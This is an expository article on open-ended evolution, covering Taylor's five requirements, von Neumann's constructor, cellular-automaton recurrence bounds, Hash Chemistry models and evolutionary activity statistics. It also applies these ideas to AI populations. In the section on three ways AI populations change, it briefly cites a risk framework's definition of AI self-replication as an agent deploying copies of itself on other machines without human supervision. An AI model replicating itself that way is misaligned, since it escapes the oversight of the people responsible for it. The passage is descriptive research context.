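# Open-ended evolution in self-modifying AI populations: whether unbounded novelty needs an unlimited medium

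## What open-ended evolution means and what it is said to require

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new, and sometimes more complex, forms without settling into a stable state. Life on Earth is the usual example. The term is used mostly in artificial life, a field whose researchers build lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry. They have wanted to produce open-ended evolution since the 1950s but have had trouble doing so. Their digital organisms copy themselves with occasional errors, pass those errors on to their offspring, and compete for limited memory or processor time, so variation, inheritance and selection are all present. Yet most such populations soon reach a nearly stable state in which nothing of a new kind appears. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, wrote that no artificial system had yet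 become so interesting that its maker was unwilling to switch it off. He took the main lesson of sixty years of digital evolution to be that variation, inheritance and selection are not sufficient for open-ended evolution.

Evolution can also stop in a test tube. Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* cites experiments in which a viral enzyme copied strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, generation after generation. Almost regardless of the strand they started with, the experimenters ended up with a small molecule of about 200 bases that the enzyme could copy very fast, and the evolution stopped there. In 1988, this result led the biologist John Maynard Smith to ask what features a system must have for evolutionary change to continue indefinitely.

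One of the earliest digital experiments illustrates most of the vocabulary. *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the first self-reproducing machines, recounts how Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian scientist, first worked on graph paper. He drew a strip of squares, each empty or holding a whole number. At every step, a number n copied itself into the square n places away, with its sign giving the direction. When two numbers landed in the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. Each number is an individual, the unit that reproduces, varies and faces selection. The strip and the copying rule are the medium, the material and rules in which individuals exist, reproduce and interact. A number's value is its genotype, the information its copies inherit. The jump it makes is its phenotype, the form or behaviour that the genotype produces.

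Barricelli's population of numbers adapted to its conditions and then stopped changing. However many mutations occurred, he complained, the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He therefore changed the rule so that a number could reproduce only with the support of a nearby "helper" number, which determined where the copy went. Numbers could now keep reproducing only as part of a group. Such groups formed on a computer at Princeton from 1953, and Barricelli reported that they exchanged material, repaired damage and suffered from parasites. He had kept reproduction and mutation but changed the rules of the medium, which allowed different kinds of things to evolve.

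Taylor's 2015 working definition of open-ended evolution was evolution in which "new, surprising, and sometimes more complex organisms continue to appear". Other definitions require complexity to grow. For example, *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of populations of language-model agents, refers to "novel and increasingly complex outcomes". Researchers have not agreed on a precise definition or measure, but the informal definition is enough to identify what a list of requirements is supposed to explain.

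### Taylor's five requirements

The list has five entries: individuals that reproduce robustly, a medium with practically unlimited possibilities, individuals that can have offspring more complex than themselves, mutational pathways to other viable individuals, and a continuing drive.

Robust reproduction means that an individual survives in its environment long enough to reproduce at least once. Designers of artificial systems have often overlooked this requirement or achieved it only by making large sacrifices. Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann designed self-reproducing automata, patterns on a grid of cells that build copies of themselves. They do not maintain or repair themselves, and a disturbance from a neighbouring pattern can wreck them. Taylor considers them unworkable for evolution in practice, whatever their merits in theory. Tierra and Avida, two platforms on which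 self-copying programs compete, solve the problem by preventing programs from writing into one another's memory. This protects the programs but restricts the medium, because they can do much less to one another.

The medium has to allow a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions, at various levels of complexity. Evolution may still never produce that diversity, and the next two requirements deal with whether it does.

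A population that starts simple can reach complex forms only if parents can have offspring more complex than themselves. Taylor describes two ways this can happen. A single parent may produce such offspring alone, by a mechanism that von Neumann worked out, or several parents may produce them jointly, as when bacteria pass genes to one another or separate organisms merge into one. Artificial life researchers have explored the joint route far less, although it has been important in biology.

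A mutational pathway is a series of small changes. Biologists picture these changes as moves on a fitness landscape, where each point is a possible individual and height represents reproductive success. A lineage is stuck if every small change leads downhill or to death, even if much fitter individuals lie across the valley. Open-ended evolution therefore needs a landscape in which viable neighbours of roughly equal or greater fitness are often within reach. Structures that can take on a second function help, because an existing part can then become the start of something else.

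Drive is whatever keeps selection pressure changing. Competition for a scarce resource is enough to create selection, but on a fixed fitness landscape a population climbs to a peak and stays there. In nature the landscape changes, largely because other organisms are part of it. Predators and prey evolve in response to each other, species alter their surroundings, and migrants reach environments that are new to their lineage. Arms races tend to increase complexity. Other kinds of drive produce change without doing so, and whether that counts as open-ended depends on the definition. An ecological drive may not be necessary. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues report in *Open-Ended Evolution* that at a 2015 workshop in York, Nathaniel Virgo argued that a static landscape might be enough if it had very many dimensions and many qualitatively different solutions reachable by small changes.

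Taylor calls the five features "necessary, and I claim sufficient". The case for necessity is that evolution stops for a different reason when each one is missing. Without robust reproduction, the population dies out. If the medium allows too few forms, evolution runs out of new ones, and if parents cannot produce anything more complex than themselves, it never reaches the more complex forms. Without pathways, a lineage stays on the nearest fitness peak, and without drive, nothing pushes it off that peak even when a path is open.

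Taylor argues that his five requirements are sufficient by sorting other proposals under them. Biologists have proposed many additions to the basic Darwinian picture, including niche construction (organisms altering the environment that selects them) and neutral networks (chains of mutations that leave fitness unchanged). Taylor assigns each proposal to one of his five headings, and none seems to be left over. This is weaker than a demonstration, since he could point to no artificial system that met all five requirements and then kept evolving. The headings are also broad. "Drive" could cover almost any new proposal about why populations keep changing, which makes the claim hard to refute. Three years earlier, Taylor's *Exploring the Concept of Open-Ended Evolution* had listed only three requirements: a practically unlimited space of phenotypes, very long mutational pathways through it, and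 changing landscapes. The York participants also concluded that there is more than one kind of open-ended evolution, so different kinds may need different sets of mechanisms. The five requirements are best treated as strong candidates for necessary conditions, while their sufficiency remains an untested conjecture.

### What the medium has to allow

"Practically unlimited" means finite but too large for any population to exhaust in the time available. In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor (2018) distinguishes theoretical open-endedness, which would need infinite possibilities, from effective open-endedness, which needs only more possibilities than evolution could visit within the lifetime of the universe. He is interested in the effective kind.

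Taylor's requirement concerns the number of viable individuals and the ways they can interact, so a long genome alone does not satisfy it. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, started one experiment with a self-copying program 1,791 bytes long. There are about 10^4313 different strings of that length, compared with around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, but almost none of those strings are viable. When Hintze followed the program for three generations, every copying error was fatal to the offspring that carried it.

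Recent simulations show why the wording mentions interactions separately. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, review a family of very simple models in which patterns compete to replicate. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns a score to patterns of any size, so larger patterns always add new possibilities. With 1,000 types of cell, there are a million ways to fill two squares and a billion ways to fill three. Every version of the model has this enormous space of possibilities, but the versions behave quite differently. In one without geography, where random pairs compete, patterns kept adapting and growing while the population gradually lost diversity. In another, where patterns anywhere on a grid could compete, a single type usually took over.

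Horiguchi and Sayama then changed only the interactions. They restricted competition to a neighbourhood and made the outcome of a share of contests depend on the particular pair of patterns instead of each pattern's separate score. They ran 30 simulations of 2,000 steps for each combination of settings. With local competition and a modest share of pair-dependent contests, a dominant pattern coexisted with many rivals and variants. The number of distinct replicating patterns was highest when about 40% of contests depended on the pair. When all contests did, patterns stayed small and simple. So two media with the same enormous stock of possible individuals can differ greatly in how much of it evolution explores. However, the size and number of patterns are limited measures of novelty, and the basic contest, in which a winner copies itself over a loser, never changes.

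The phrase "at various levels of complexity" points to changes in what an individual is. Single cells, for example, gave rise to multicellular bodies whose cells no longer reproduce as independent organisms. Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called such events major transitions. Barricelli's groups of numbers were a rudimentary case. No such transition can occur if a designer fixes in advance what counts as an organism, so Taylor wants the organisation of individuals to be able to evolve too. Wolfgang Banzhaf, a computer scientist, made the related point in York that the combinations available at any one level are bounded, but novelty can be unbounded in practice if the number of levels can grow.

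The hardest part of the requirement is allowing for new ways of sensing and acting. Artificial life researchers have mostly studied the evolution of information processing, such as programs that come to compute logical functions. But in some of the largest events in the history of life, organisms became able to detect or affect something in their surroundings that had previously made no difference to them. Taylor asks for a medium in which new sensors and effectors (organs or devices that act on the world) can appear without a designer programming them in.

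Barricelli's later work shows how easily a design rules this out. In 1959 and 1960, he used a board game, Tac Tix, to decide which of his groups of numbers won a contested square, and treated a stretch of sixteen numbers in each group as its strategy. Play improved in several runs, but those sixteen numbers could only encode Tac Tix moves, so no group could ever evolve to play a different game. Taylor calls innovations within such limits "more-of-the-same".

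According to Taylor, a medium could do better if its components had several properties at once. An enzyme that evolved to speed up one reaction may happen to speed up a second, and if the second becomes useful, selection can act on that ability too. Physical matter offers such side effects everywhere, since any structure has mechanical, chemical and electrical properties whether or not organisms currently use them. In a simulated world, a property generally exists only if someone wrote it into the rules, and most simulated worlds offer few side effects. Taylor suggests either building richer laws into the simulation or opening it to outside resources such as the internet, where software agents could find and use data sources their designers had not anticipated.

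It also matters how much of the individual lies inside the medium. In a genetic algorithm, an optimisation method in which an outside program copies, mutates and selects candidate solutions, the candidates never interact with one another and the copying procedure stays as the programmer wrote it. In von Neumann's grid, every working part of an organism is made of the same kind of cells as everything else, and any part could in principle change. Taylor calls this embeddedness. Anything the designer leaves outside the medium is hard-wired and can evolve only in ways the designer has provided for.

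### Von Neumann's double use of inherited information

Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could make something more complicated than itself. Ordinary experience suggests that it cannot, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it turns out. His solution has three components and a tape:

- A, a constructor, which reads a description of any machine X and builds X. The description is written φ(X).
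- B, a copier, which makes a second copy of φ(X) without acting on what it says.
- C, a controller, which runs the copier and the constructor, attaches the new copy of the description to the new machine, and releases the pair.

Suppose that the tape describes A, B and C themselves. With an arrow standing for "builds", the result is

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

and the machine has reproduced. The parent uses the tape twice. The constructor interprets it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it uninterpreted. The second use avoids an infinite regress. If the offspring could get its tape only by following instructions on the parent's tape, that tape would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another description, and so on without end.

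The double use also allows for increasing complexity. Add to the tape a description of some further device D, which the parent does not have:

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C + D) → A + B + C + D + φ(A + B + C + D)

The offspring has D and will pass it on. The copier can copy a description of any complexity, so nothing in the scheme limits what D may be. If a random change turns the description of D into that of a slightly different device, D′, the offspring will have D′, still reproduce, and pass on the change. An error in the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile.

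Living cells work this way. They read their DNA to build proteins and copy it as a plain sequence when they divide. In Taylor's view, programs in Tierra also qualify, but the relation between their genotype and phenotype is fixed because the virtual processor that interprets them cannot evolve.

Hintze applied the scheme to small language models, networks that predict text. The inherited information, or genome, is a short text. The surrounding software, which Hintze calls the box, runs this text as a program that builds and trains a new network. The text is also the training data, so the new network learns to reproduce it on request. Errors in that reproduction are the mutations. The box stands in for physics and chemistry, applying the same rules to every organism without ever inspecting a genome.

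### Three ways an AI population can change

A present-day AI agent has two main parts. The base model is a trained network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned. The harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent. A population of such agents can change by copying weights exactly, rewriting the harness, or training successors.

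Safety researchers usually use "AI self-replication" to mean exact copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. Making a copy takes no more than copying a file. Hintze argues that a lineage that reproduces only this way cannot evolve, because a perfect copy has no heritable variation. The population can still grow and spread. If several different models were copying themselves, selection could also favour one over another, but no new variant would arise.

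In harness rewriting, the agent edits the software around its base model but leaves the model unchanged. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) pairs a frozen model with a harness that changes from round to round. The harness consists of all the source code that runs the agent, together with notes on earlier changes, and the agent can revise its instructions, tools and memory handling. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a much more cautious version, in which the model examines records of its own runs and proposes limited edits, which are kept only if they pass a test. This method raised success rates in all nine pairings of three models with three benchmarks, but the paper explicitly distinguishes such bounded editing from open-ended self-improvement. In von Neumann's terms, the harness is the tape, and the frozen model does much of the interpreting,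 like the virtual processor in Tierra. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes changing the model and harness together as an open research problem, partly because new weights fail in new ways and make the old harness's checks obsolete.

Training successors changes the weights. The parent may write the program that trains its offspring, as in Hintze's small models, or produce the text from which the offspring learns. It may also copy its own weights and fine-tune the copy by training it further on chosen material. Hintze also tested a related method, in which a program expressed by the weights copies them with random mutations. Depending on the method, the offspring inherits a short program, part of the parent's knowledge, or nearly all of its weights.

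Exact copying may meet the requirement of robust reproduction almost perfectly and the others hardly at all. Harness rewriting changes program code, a medium with practically unlimited forms, but a frozen model interprets that code, and a fixed benchmark often replaces a lasting drive. Training successors allows changes to the weights themselves to be inherited, which perhaps permits a wider range of new abilities, but it can make reproduction slow, expensive and liable to lose much of what the parent knew.

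## Theoretical arguments on whether the medium must be unlimited

Taylor's requirement of a practically unlimited medium rests on the argument that an isolated system with a finite number of possible states must eventually run out of new ones. The argument is sound, but for most systems of interest this would take far longer than the age of the universe.

### Why a closed, finite system repeats

An elementary cellular automaton is a small example of the argument. It is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, with the ends joined to form a ring. At every step, each cell takes a new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight different patterns, so a rule is a list of eight new values, one per pattern, and there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. A rule's number is this list read in binary, so Rule 30 is 00011110.

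A ring of w cells has 2^w possible states, so it must return to an earlier state within 2^w steps. Under a fixed rule each state has exactly one successor, so once a state recurs, the ring repeats the same sequence forever. For example, a ring of four cells has 16 states. If it starts at 0001 under Rule 30, it goes to 1011, then 0010, then 0111, and after eight steps it is back at 0001. It repeats this loop forever and never reaches the other eight states.

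This conclusion holds only if the system is finite, deterministic and closed. An infinite ring need never repeat. Random errors could keep the 16-state ring from settling into a repeating cycle, but they would not add any new states. The bound also doubles with each added cell. Seven cells give 128 states, and a ring of 89 cells has more states than there have been nanoseconds since the Big Bang.

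### How part of a finite system can outlast its own bound

Organisms are not closed systems. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, studied what happens to one part of a larger system when its surroundings can change its rule. They call that part the organism and the rest the environment, and they propose two definitions:

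- Unbounded evolution: the organism's sequence of states, or its sequence of rules, runs without repeating for longer than the recurrence time of an isolated system of the same size. For w binary cells, that means longer than 2^w steps.
- Innovation: the organism passes through a sequence of states that no isolated system of the same size could produce under any fixed rule.

A system counts as open-ended only if it meets both definitions. The second excludes a trivial case, in which a stretch of cells inside a longer, fixed-rule automaton may run past its own bound only because new values keep arriving at its edges. A larger isolated automaton with the same rule would behave the same way.

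A changing rule lets the organism exceed its bound because the same state can have different successors at different times. A ring with a fixed rule repeats its earlier sequence once it returns to 0001, but if the rule has changed in the meantime, 0001 may lead to a different state.

Adams and colleagues compared three ways of changing the rule. In the state-dependent version, the program flipped the rule's answer for each three-cell pattern that occurred in the organism at least as frequently as in the environment. In one example, the only such pattern was 101, so Rule 30 (00011110) became Rule 62 (00111110). In the environment-driven version, the values of the environment's eight cells served as the organism's rule. In the random version, each of the rule's eight answers flipped with a probability of one half at every step.

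The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both definitions.

| Cells in organism | Fixed rule | State-dependent, environment of equal size | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as large | Environment-driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
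| 7 | 0 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

The environment-driven and random versions did well in tiny organisms but produced no open-ended runs at eight cells. The state-dependent version held up better, especially with a larger environment, but it produced no open-ended runs at any width when the environment was half the organism's size. Adams and colleagues conclude that state-dependence is the only one of the three mechanisms that scales. That is a lot to infer from five widths, the largest with 128 states, especially since even the best set of state-dependent results falls from 28% to 5%.

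In a follow-up, *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata*, Adams (2021) let two three-cell automata both change their rules. No open-ended runs appeared when the rules depended on both automata's states, although a similar dependence had produced them before. Open-ended runs did appear when the program chose at random, at each step, which states the rules depended on. Adams also reports open-ended runs for automata whose rule depended only on their own state. This is hard to reconcile with the recurrence bound, since such an automaton is in effect isolated and has only eight states.

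In the 2016 state-dependent model, the organism's state, its rule and the environment's state together form a closed, deterministic system. With seven cells each for organism and environment, there are 2^7 × 2^8 × 2^7 = 4,194,304 possible configurations, so the whole system must repeat within that many steps. Adams and colleagues accept this and hold that only a subsystem can be open-ended in their sense.

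Their sense of open-endedness is also weaker than Taylor's. A seven-cell organism has only 128 possible states, so one that runs for 1,000 steps without repeating its sequence of states is mostly revisiting old states in a new order. The experiments show that larger surroundings can give a small part of a system a longer history before it repeats, but not that a small medium can keep producing new forms.

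### Counting what a population could try

In practice, the number of possible forms matters only relative to the number that evolution has time to try. Suppose a genotype is a string of 20 bits. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 such strings, and a population of 1,000 that tried only new ones would get through them all in about 1,050 generations. If it drew strings at random, repeats included, it would need about 15,000 generations to try every one, or a little over four hours at one generation a second.

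There are too many possible 1,000-byte programs to try them all. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^1000, or about 10^2408, different programs. A billion trials a second since the Big Bang would come to fewer than 10^27. If every atom in the observable universe had run trials at that rate, the total would still be below 10^107.

Taylor's requirement concerns viable individuals, and counting possible genotypes overstates their number. By the genotype count, almost any medium qualifies, because twelve bytes have more possible values than a billion trials a second could have covered since the Big Bang. Yet digital organisms with far longer genomes have stopped producing anything new.

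Most strings do not work as programs, as the fatal copying errors in Hintze's program showed. A population only tries variants close to its living members. A 1,000-byte program has 255,000 variants that differ from it in one byte, and if none of those survive, the rest of the 10^2408 possible programs of that length are effectively out of reach.

Many of the strings that work are also equivalent. Zachar and Szathmáry (2010), in *A New Replicator*, treat two individuals as equivalent if selection in a given environment cannot sort them better than chance. Their example is a pair of three-letter DNA "words", written UCA and AGU in RNA, that differ at every position but specify the same amino acid. Sixty-one such words specify the 20 amino acids of ordinary proteins, so a gene 100 words long has about 10^178 possible spellings but can encode only about 10^130 different proteins. Many of those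 proteins would do the same job or none.

Still, overcounting does not by itself make a medium too small. Suppose that only one 1,000-byte program in 10^1000 were viable, and that each viable program had 10^1000 equivalents. About 10^408 distinct kinds would remain, far more than any population could try. The greater danger is that no path connects the viable kinds.

Genotype counts can also be too low. Taylor writes the production of a phenotype p as

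p = M(g, c_a, c_b)

where g is the genotype, c_a the physical surroundings, c_b the other organisms nearby, and M the process of development under the fixed laws of the medium. One genotype can give different phenotypes in different company. Taylor concludes that even a fixed set of genotypes could yield new kinds of phenotype, if the parts they specify have properties that organisms have not yet put to use. A longer genome helps only if the extra genes can specify new traits.

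### Limited and unlimited heredity

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had made a similar distinction in biology. They called heredity limited if a replicator (anything that multiplies by copying) can exist in only a few stable states, and unlimited if it can encode "a practically infinite set of varieties". Szathmáry later added that the distinction depends on the size of the population.

Zachar and Szathmáry distinguish limited from unlimited heredity by comparing the number of possible states of a replicator, S, with the number of individuals in the population, N. Heredity is limited if N is greater than S and unlimited otherwise. A DNA strand of n bases has 4^n possible sequences, so in a population of a billion, strands of 14 bases have limited heredity (about 268 million sequences) and strands of 15 have unlimited heredity (about 1.07 billion). If S = 1, every copy is exact, as when AI models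 multiply only by copying their weights.

Unlimited heredity comes from modularity. DNA consists of interchangeable units, and the copying machinery copies them the same way in any order, so each added base multiplies the number of possible sequences by four. In the formose reaction, by contrast, a small molecule, glycolaldehyde, produces more glycolaldehyde through a cycle of reactions. The molecule has no parts that could vary and still be copied, so the cycle can pass on only one bit of information, which is whether it is present.

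Comparing S with N is too lenient a test for open-ended evolution. The population of 1,000 with 20-bit genotypes passes, with about a thousand possible types per individual, but still runs out of new types in about 1,050 generations. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) quotes a stricter wording from Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's 1995 book, in which the number of possible types "by far exceeds the number of individuals". How large the excess must be depends on how long evolution is to continue. It would therefore be better to compare S with the total number of individuals that will ever live, which is roughly N multiplied by the number of generations.

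Biologists often call DNA's possibilities infinite, usually in a loose sense. *Transferable measurements of Heredity in models of the Origins of Life* (2015) gives the usual reason, which is that a genome can grow longer whenever there is more information to store. *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an inherent limit on the predictability* (2011) uses the same idealisation to derive limits on predicting evolution, matching the possible states of a population one to one with the positive integers. It acknowledges, however, that the supply of chemical building blocks is finite, so the true number of states is only "effectively infinite".

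### Sayama's cardinality leap

Sayama (2019), in *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution*, treats evolution as a search through a set of possible individuals that includes a form virtually nothing else can beat. If the set is finite, a search that keeps finding new types must eventually reach that form, which then takes over, and evolution stops. If the set is infinite, the search can in principle continue forever without reaching it.

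Sayama proposes getting an infinite set from a finite list of parts by counting combinations of parts as individuals. For example, oxygen and hydrogen atoms can form O₂, H₂O and larger molecules, each of which is a new entity. If there is no limit on size, the number of possible combinations is infinite. Sayama calls this jump a cardinality leap, because the cardinality of a set is its size, and suggests that many major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of cells with organelles, were leaps of this kind.

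Sayama describes a further leap, from an infinite set whose members could be listed one by one to a set too large for even an infinite list. A search of the larger set would have almost no chance of finding the best form, however long it ran. But finite combinations of listable parts can also be listed, so this leap requires individuals with infinitely many parts. Nothing physical has infinitely many parts, so only the leap from a finite set to a listable infinite one could matter in practice.

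Even an infinite set of forms does not guarantee useful novelty. In Sayama's example, an individual with a description of length L has a fitness of 1 − 1/L. Longer is always better, so no best form exists. But the gain from extra length soon becomes too small to detect within that world, so all long individuals are effectively equally fit. The argument also assumes that each form has a fixed fitness. If fitness depends on which rivals are present, no form need stay the best, whether the set is finite or infinite.

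### What the Hash Chemistry models demonstrate

Sayama built Hash Chemistry to demonstrate the leap. In the original version, particles of 1,000 types drift around a square. The program repeatedly picks a group of neighbouring particles, uses a hash function to give the whole group a score between 0 and 1, and copies or deletes the group depending on the score. The same group always gets the same score, so evolution has something to adapt to.

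In 50 runs of 2,000 steps that escaped early extinction, all 1,000 particle types soon appeared. The number of different groups that had copied themselves kept rising almost linearly, into the tens of thousands, and their average size grew modestly to about four particles.

In control experiments, Sayama replaced the hash function with fresh random numbers, so that a group's score at one moment did not predict its score at the next. All 100 populations died out. With more favorable random numbers, most populations survived and produced about three times as many different groups as the real model, but average group size stopped increasing. A huge space of combinations thus supplies novelty without adaptation, and selection reduced the number of new types. Only the growth in group size in the real model was evidence of evolution, and that growth was small.

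The original model also allowed only a finite number of possible groups, because Sayama had capped particle density to keep the computation manageable. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (Sayama, 2024) removed both the cap and the space, and represented each individual as an explicit collection of items. In 100 runs of 2,000 steps, the average size of a replicating collection rose from about one item to between five and six.

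Sayama describes this growth as unbounded because a logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, fitted the data better than a curve that levels off. But the logarithmic curve accounted for only slightly more of the variation, 99.8% against 99.6% for the levelling curve, which had a ceiling of about 13 items. Growth without a mathematical limit can also amount to very little in practice. If the logarithmic curve held indefinitely, the average collection would reach 20 items after about 36 million steps and 100 items after about 10^31 steps. The runs also got stuck on local fitness peaks for long periods.

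Later versions brought back space. In *Structural Cellular Hash Chemistry* (Sayama, 2024), individuals are clusters of touching cells on a 100-by-100 grid. Sayama discarded 13 of 100 runs in which little happened. In the other 87, patterns grew to about five cells on average, and tens of thousands of different patterns appeared. Around steps 500 to 700, the average hash score began to fall because the patterns had become crowded and selection now partly favoured those that could withstand damage from neighbours, a trait the scoring formula did not include.

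Horiguchi and Sayama have since run this model for 20,000 steps, ten times as long as before. On grids up to about 300 cells across, average pattern size levelled off at two or three cells, but new patterns kept appearing without clear saturation. The longer runs used a different hash function, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but they give little support to the idea that pattern size would have kept rising.

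On grids of 320 cells or more, one structure instead grew to tens of thousands of cells and monopolised replication in about half of the runs or more. This happened because the contest procedure picked cells at random, so a pattern with twice as many cells took part in about twice as many contests. On small grids, the edges stopped growing patterns before they could take over. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined the edges together, 29 of 30 runs produced a giant structure, even on the smaller grids. In this model, more room made it easier for one individual to crowd out the rest.

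### A vast space without pathways or drive

The Hash Chemistry family also provides evidence against the converse claim, that a vast medium is enough. The first grid-based version had the same unlimited combinations as the others, and its patterns interacted in space, but it showed no meaningful adaptation or growth. Horiguchi and Sayama attribute this to the lack of explicit boundaries around individuals. The structural version added such boundaries and succeeded. It also replaced four-way contests with two-way ones, so the boundaries may not explain all of the improvement, but the earlier version clearly did not fail because its space was too small.

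A toy calculation shows the separate effects of pathways and drive. Genotypes are strings of 1,000 bits, so there are about 10^301 of them, and fitness is the number of 1s. Pathways are as good as they could be, since every string except the best has a fitter neighbour one bit away. A lineage that starts from a random string, tries one random bit change at a time and keeps the improvements will reach the string of all 1s after about 7,000 trials. It then stops, having tried almost none of the possibilities, because nothing drives it further. If instead every one-bit change to a viable string is fatal, the lineage never leaves its starting point, however much the environment changes.

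Taylor reaches the same conclusion in more general terms. If organisms could evolve their own mutation processes, or the way their genes build a body, they might escape a local fitness peak. But evolution would still stop once every individual had reached the highest fitness that a fixed evaluation allows.

Constant pressure to change cannot make up for a limited medium either. If the selection target kept moving, a population with 20-bit genotypes would never stop changing. But after it had been through all of its roughly one million possible genotypes, it could only return to old ones.

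### Literal infinity and practical purposes

By the recurrence argument, a closed, finite system cannot produce new states for ever, which settles the literal question. But a definition that demanded endless novelty would be too strict to be useful, because it would rule out life on Earth, the one example that everyone accepts. Sayama grants that the set of possible individuals is finite in every real living system, since nothing can be bigger than its environment.

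Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for practical purposes. The counting does establish an upper limit, since a population can never produce more new forms than there are viable, distinct forms within its reach. How large a medium evolution needs therefore depends on how long it is meant to continue, and a medium that is ample for a thousand generations may be too small for a million. Researchers also disagree about whether a search through a fixed space counts as open-ended. Banzhaf and several co-authors say it does not, while Taylor counts it as "exploratory" open-endedness.

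The finite size of a computer's memory is irrelevant here. One gigabyte has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. A digital population that stabilizes after a few thousand generations has not run out of states, so the cause must lie in which forms are viable, which of them mutation can reach, and which ones selection favors.

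## How anyone could tell that novelty is unbounded

A population that has produced new forms for a million generations may still stop in the next one, so no finite record can prove that its novelty is unbounded. For example, curves with and without a ceiling fitted Sayama's growth data almost equally well. Researchers can only choose a measure, follow it for as long as their resources allow, and extrapolate.

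Whether unbounded novelty needs an unlimited medium depends partly on the definition. Soros and colleagues list several. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's requires that possible types far outnumber individuals. This describes only the medium, so a huge medium is enough by definition. Most other definitions concern what a population actually does, and under those the question remains open.

### Counting what persists

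Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a test based on the idea that useful innovations tend to last. The researcher first decides what to count, such as genotypes in a simulation or families of organisms in the fossil record. Each of these components gets a counter, which rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. The counter's value is the component's activity. Three evolutionary activity statistics follow:

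- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the sum of all their counters divided by diversity.
- New activity is the sum of the counters that fall in a narrow window, just high enough that luck is an unlikely explanation, divided by diversity.

Suppose three genotypes have existed for 5, 3 and 1 steps, and the window runs from 2 to 4. Diversity is 3, mean activity is 9/3 = 3, and new activity is 3/3 = 1.

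Some genotypes survive by luck, so the test needs a control. Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths as the real run, but the program picks at random which individual reproduces or dies, so no genotype in the shadow survives because it is well adapted. The researchers then compared how often each activity level occurred in the two runs. Low levels were more common in the shadow and high levels in the real run, and they centred the window on the level where the two curves crossed. They also subtracted the shadow's activity from the real run's.

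The combination of the three statistics determines the class. The table includes patterns that other researchers added later.

| Evolutionary activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | bounded | zero | zero |
| Uncreative | bounded | zero | unbounded |
| Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded |
| Unbounded, original pattern | unbounded | positive | bounded |
| Unbounded, later additions | bounded or unbounded | positive | unbounded |

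Bedau and colleagues tried the test on Echo, a simulation by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Depending on the settings, Echo showed either no adaptive activity or bounded activity. Only the fossil record since the Cambrian period showed unbounded activity.

A measure counts as unbounded here only if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. Formally, that value divided by the time elapsed must stay above zero as time goes to infinity. Logarithmic growth, like Sayama's fitted curve, therefore counts as bounded even though it has no ceiling. A simulation with room for a fixed number of individuals can never have unbounded diversity in this sense.

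Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* relaxed the requirement, asking only that diversity keep growing until resources run short, because even the Earth's diversity cannot exceed its number of molecules. Some very simple models met this requirement. In one, parasites with 32-bit genotypes spread across a grid of 256 by 256 unchanging hosts. A parasite could displace a neighbour if it matched the host's 32 bits at least as well. Maley stopped each run when half the grid was full. Diversity and mean activity were still rising, and new activity was positive but below the shadow's, so Maley had to assume that its upward trend would continue.

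That grid holds at most 65,536 parasites, and no parasite can match more than 32 bits. Maley classified the model as unbounded but wrote that its products "would never surprise us" and that nobody would be satisfied with it as an open-ended system. A small medium can evidently pass the test if observation ends early enough.

The statistics have other weaknesses. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon applied them to Geb, a simulated world that passed the test, and then looked for faults in the test itself. When diversity is bounded, a single component that never dies out makes mean activity grow forever, so Channon recommended the median. The shadow also drifts away from the run it is supposed to match. Channon's remedy was to reset it at regular intervals to an exact copy of the real population. A component then gains a point if it survives to the next check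 only in the real run, and loses one if it survives only in the shadow.

Resetting does not help with what Bedau and colleagues call the emergence problem. Someone has to decide in advance what to count, so the statistics cannot directly detect a new kind of component. Bedau and colleagues expected large innovations to show up indirectly, as multicellular life would in a count of cell types. That seems reasonable for major transitions but is less reassuring about smaller changes.

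### Measuring degrees of open-endedness

Instead of sorting systems into open-ended and not, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, treat open-endedness as a matter of degree. MODES stands for Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems, and it has four measures:

- Change: whether the information in the population's components keeps changing.
- Novelty: whether components appear that have not existed before.
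- Complexity: whether more complex components evolve.
- Ecology: whether a diversity of types coexists.

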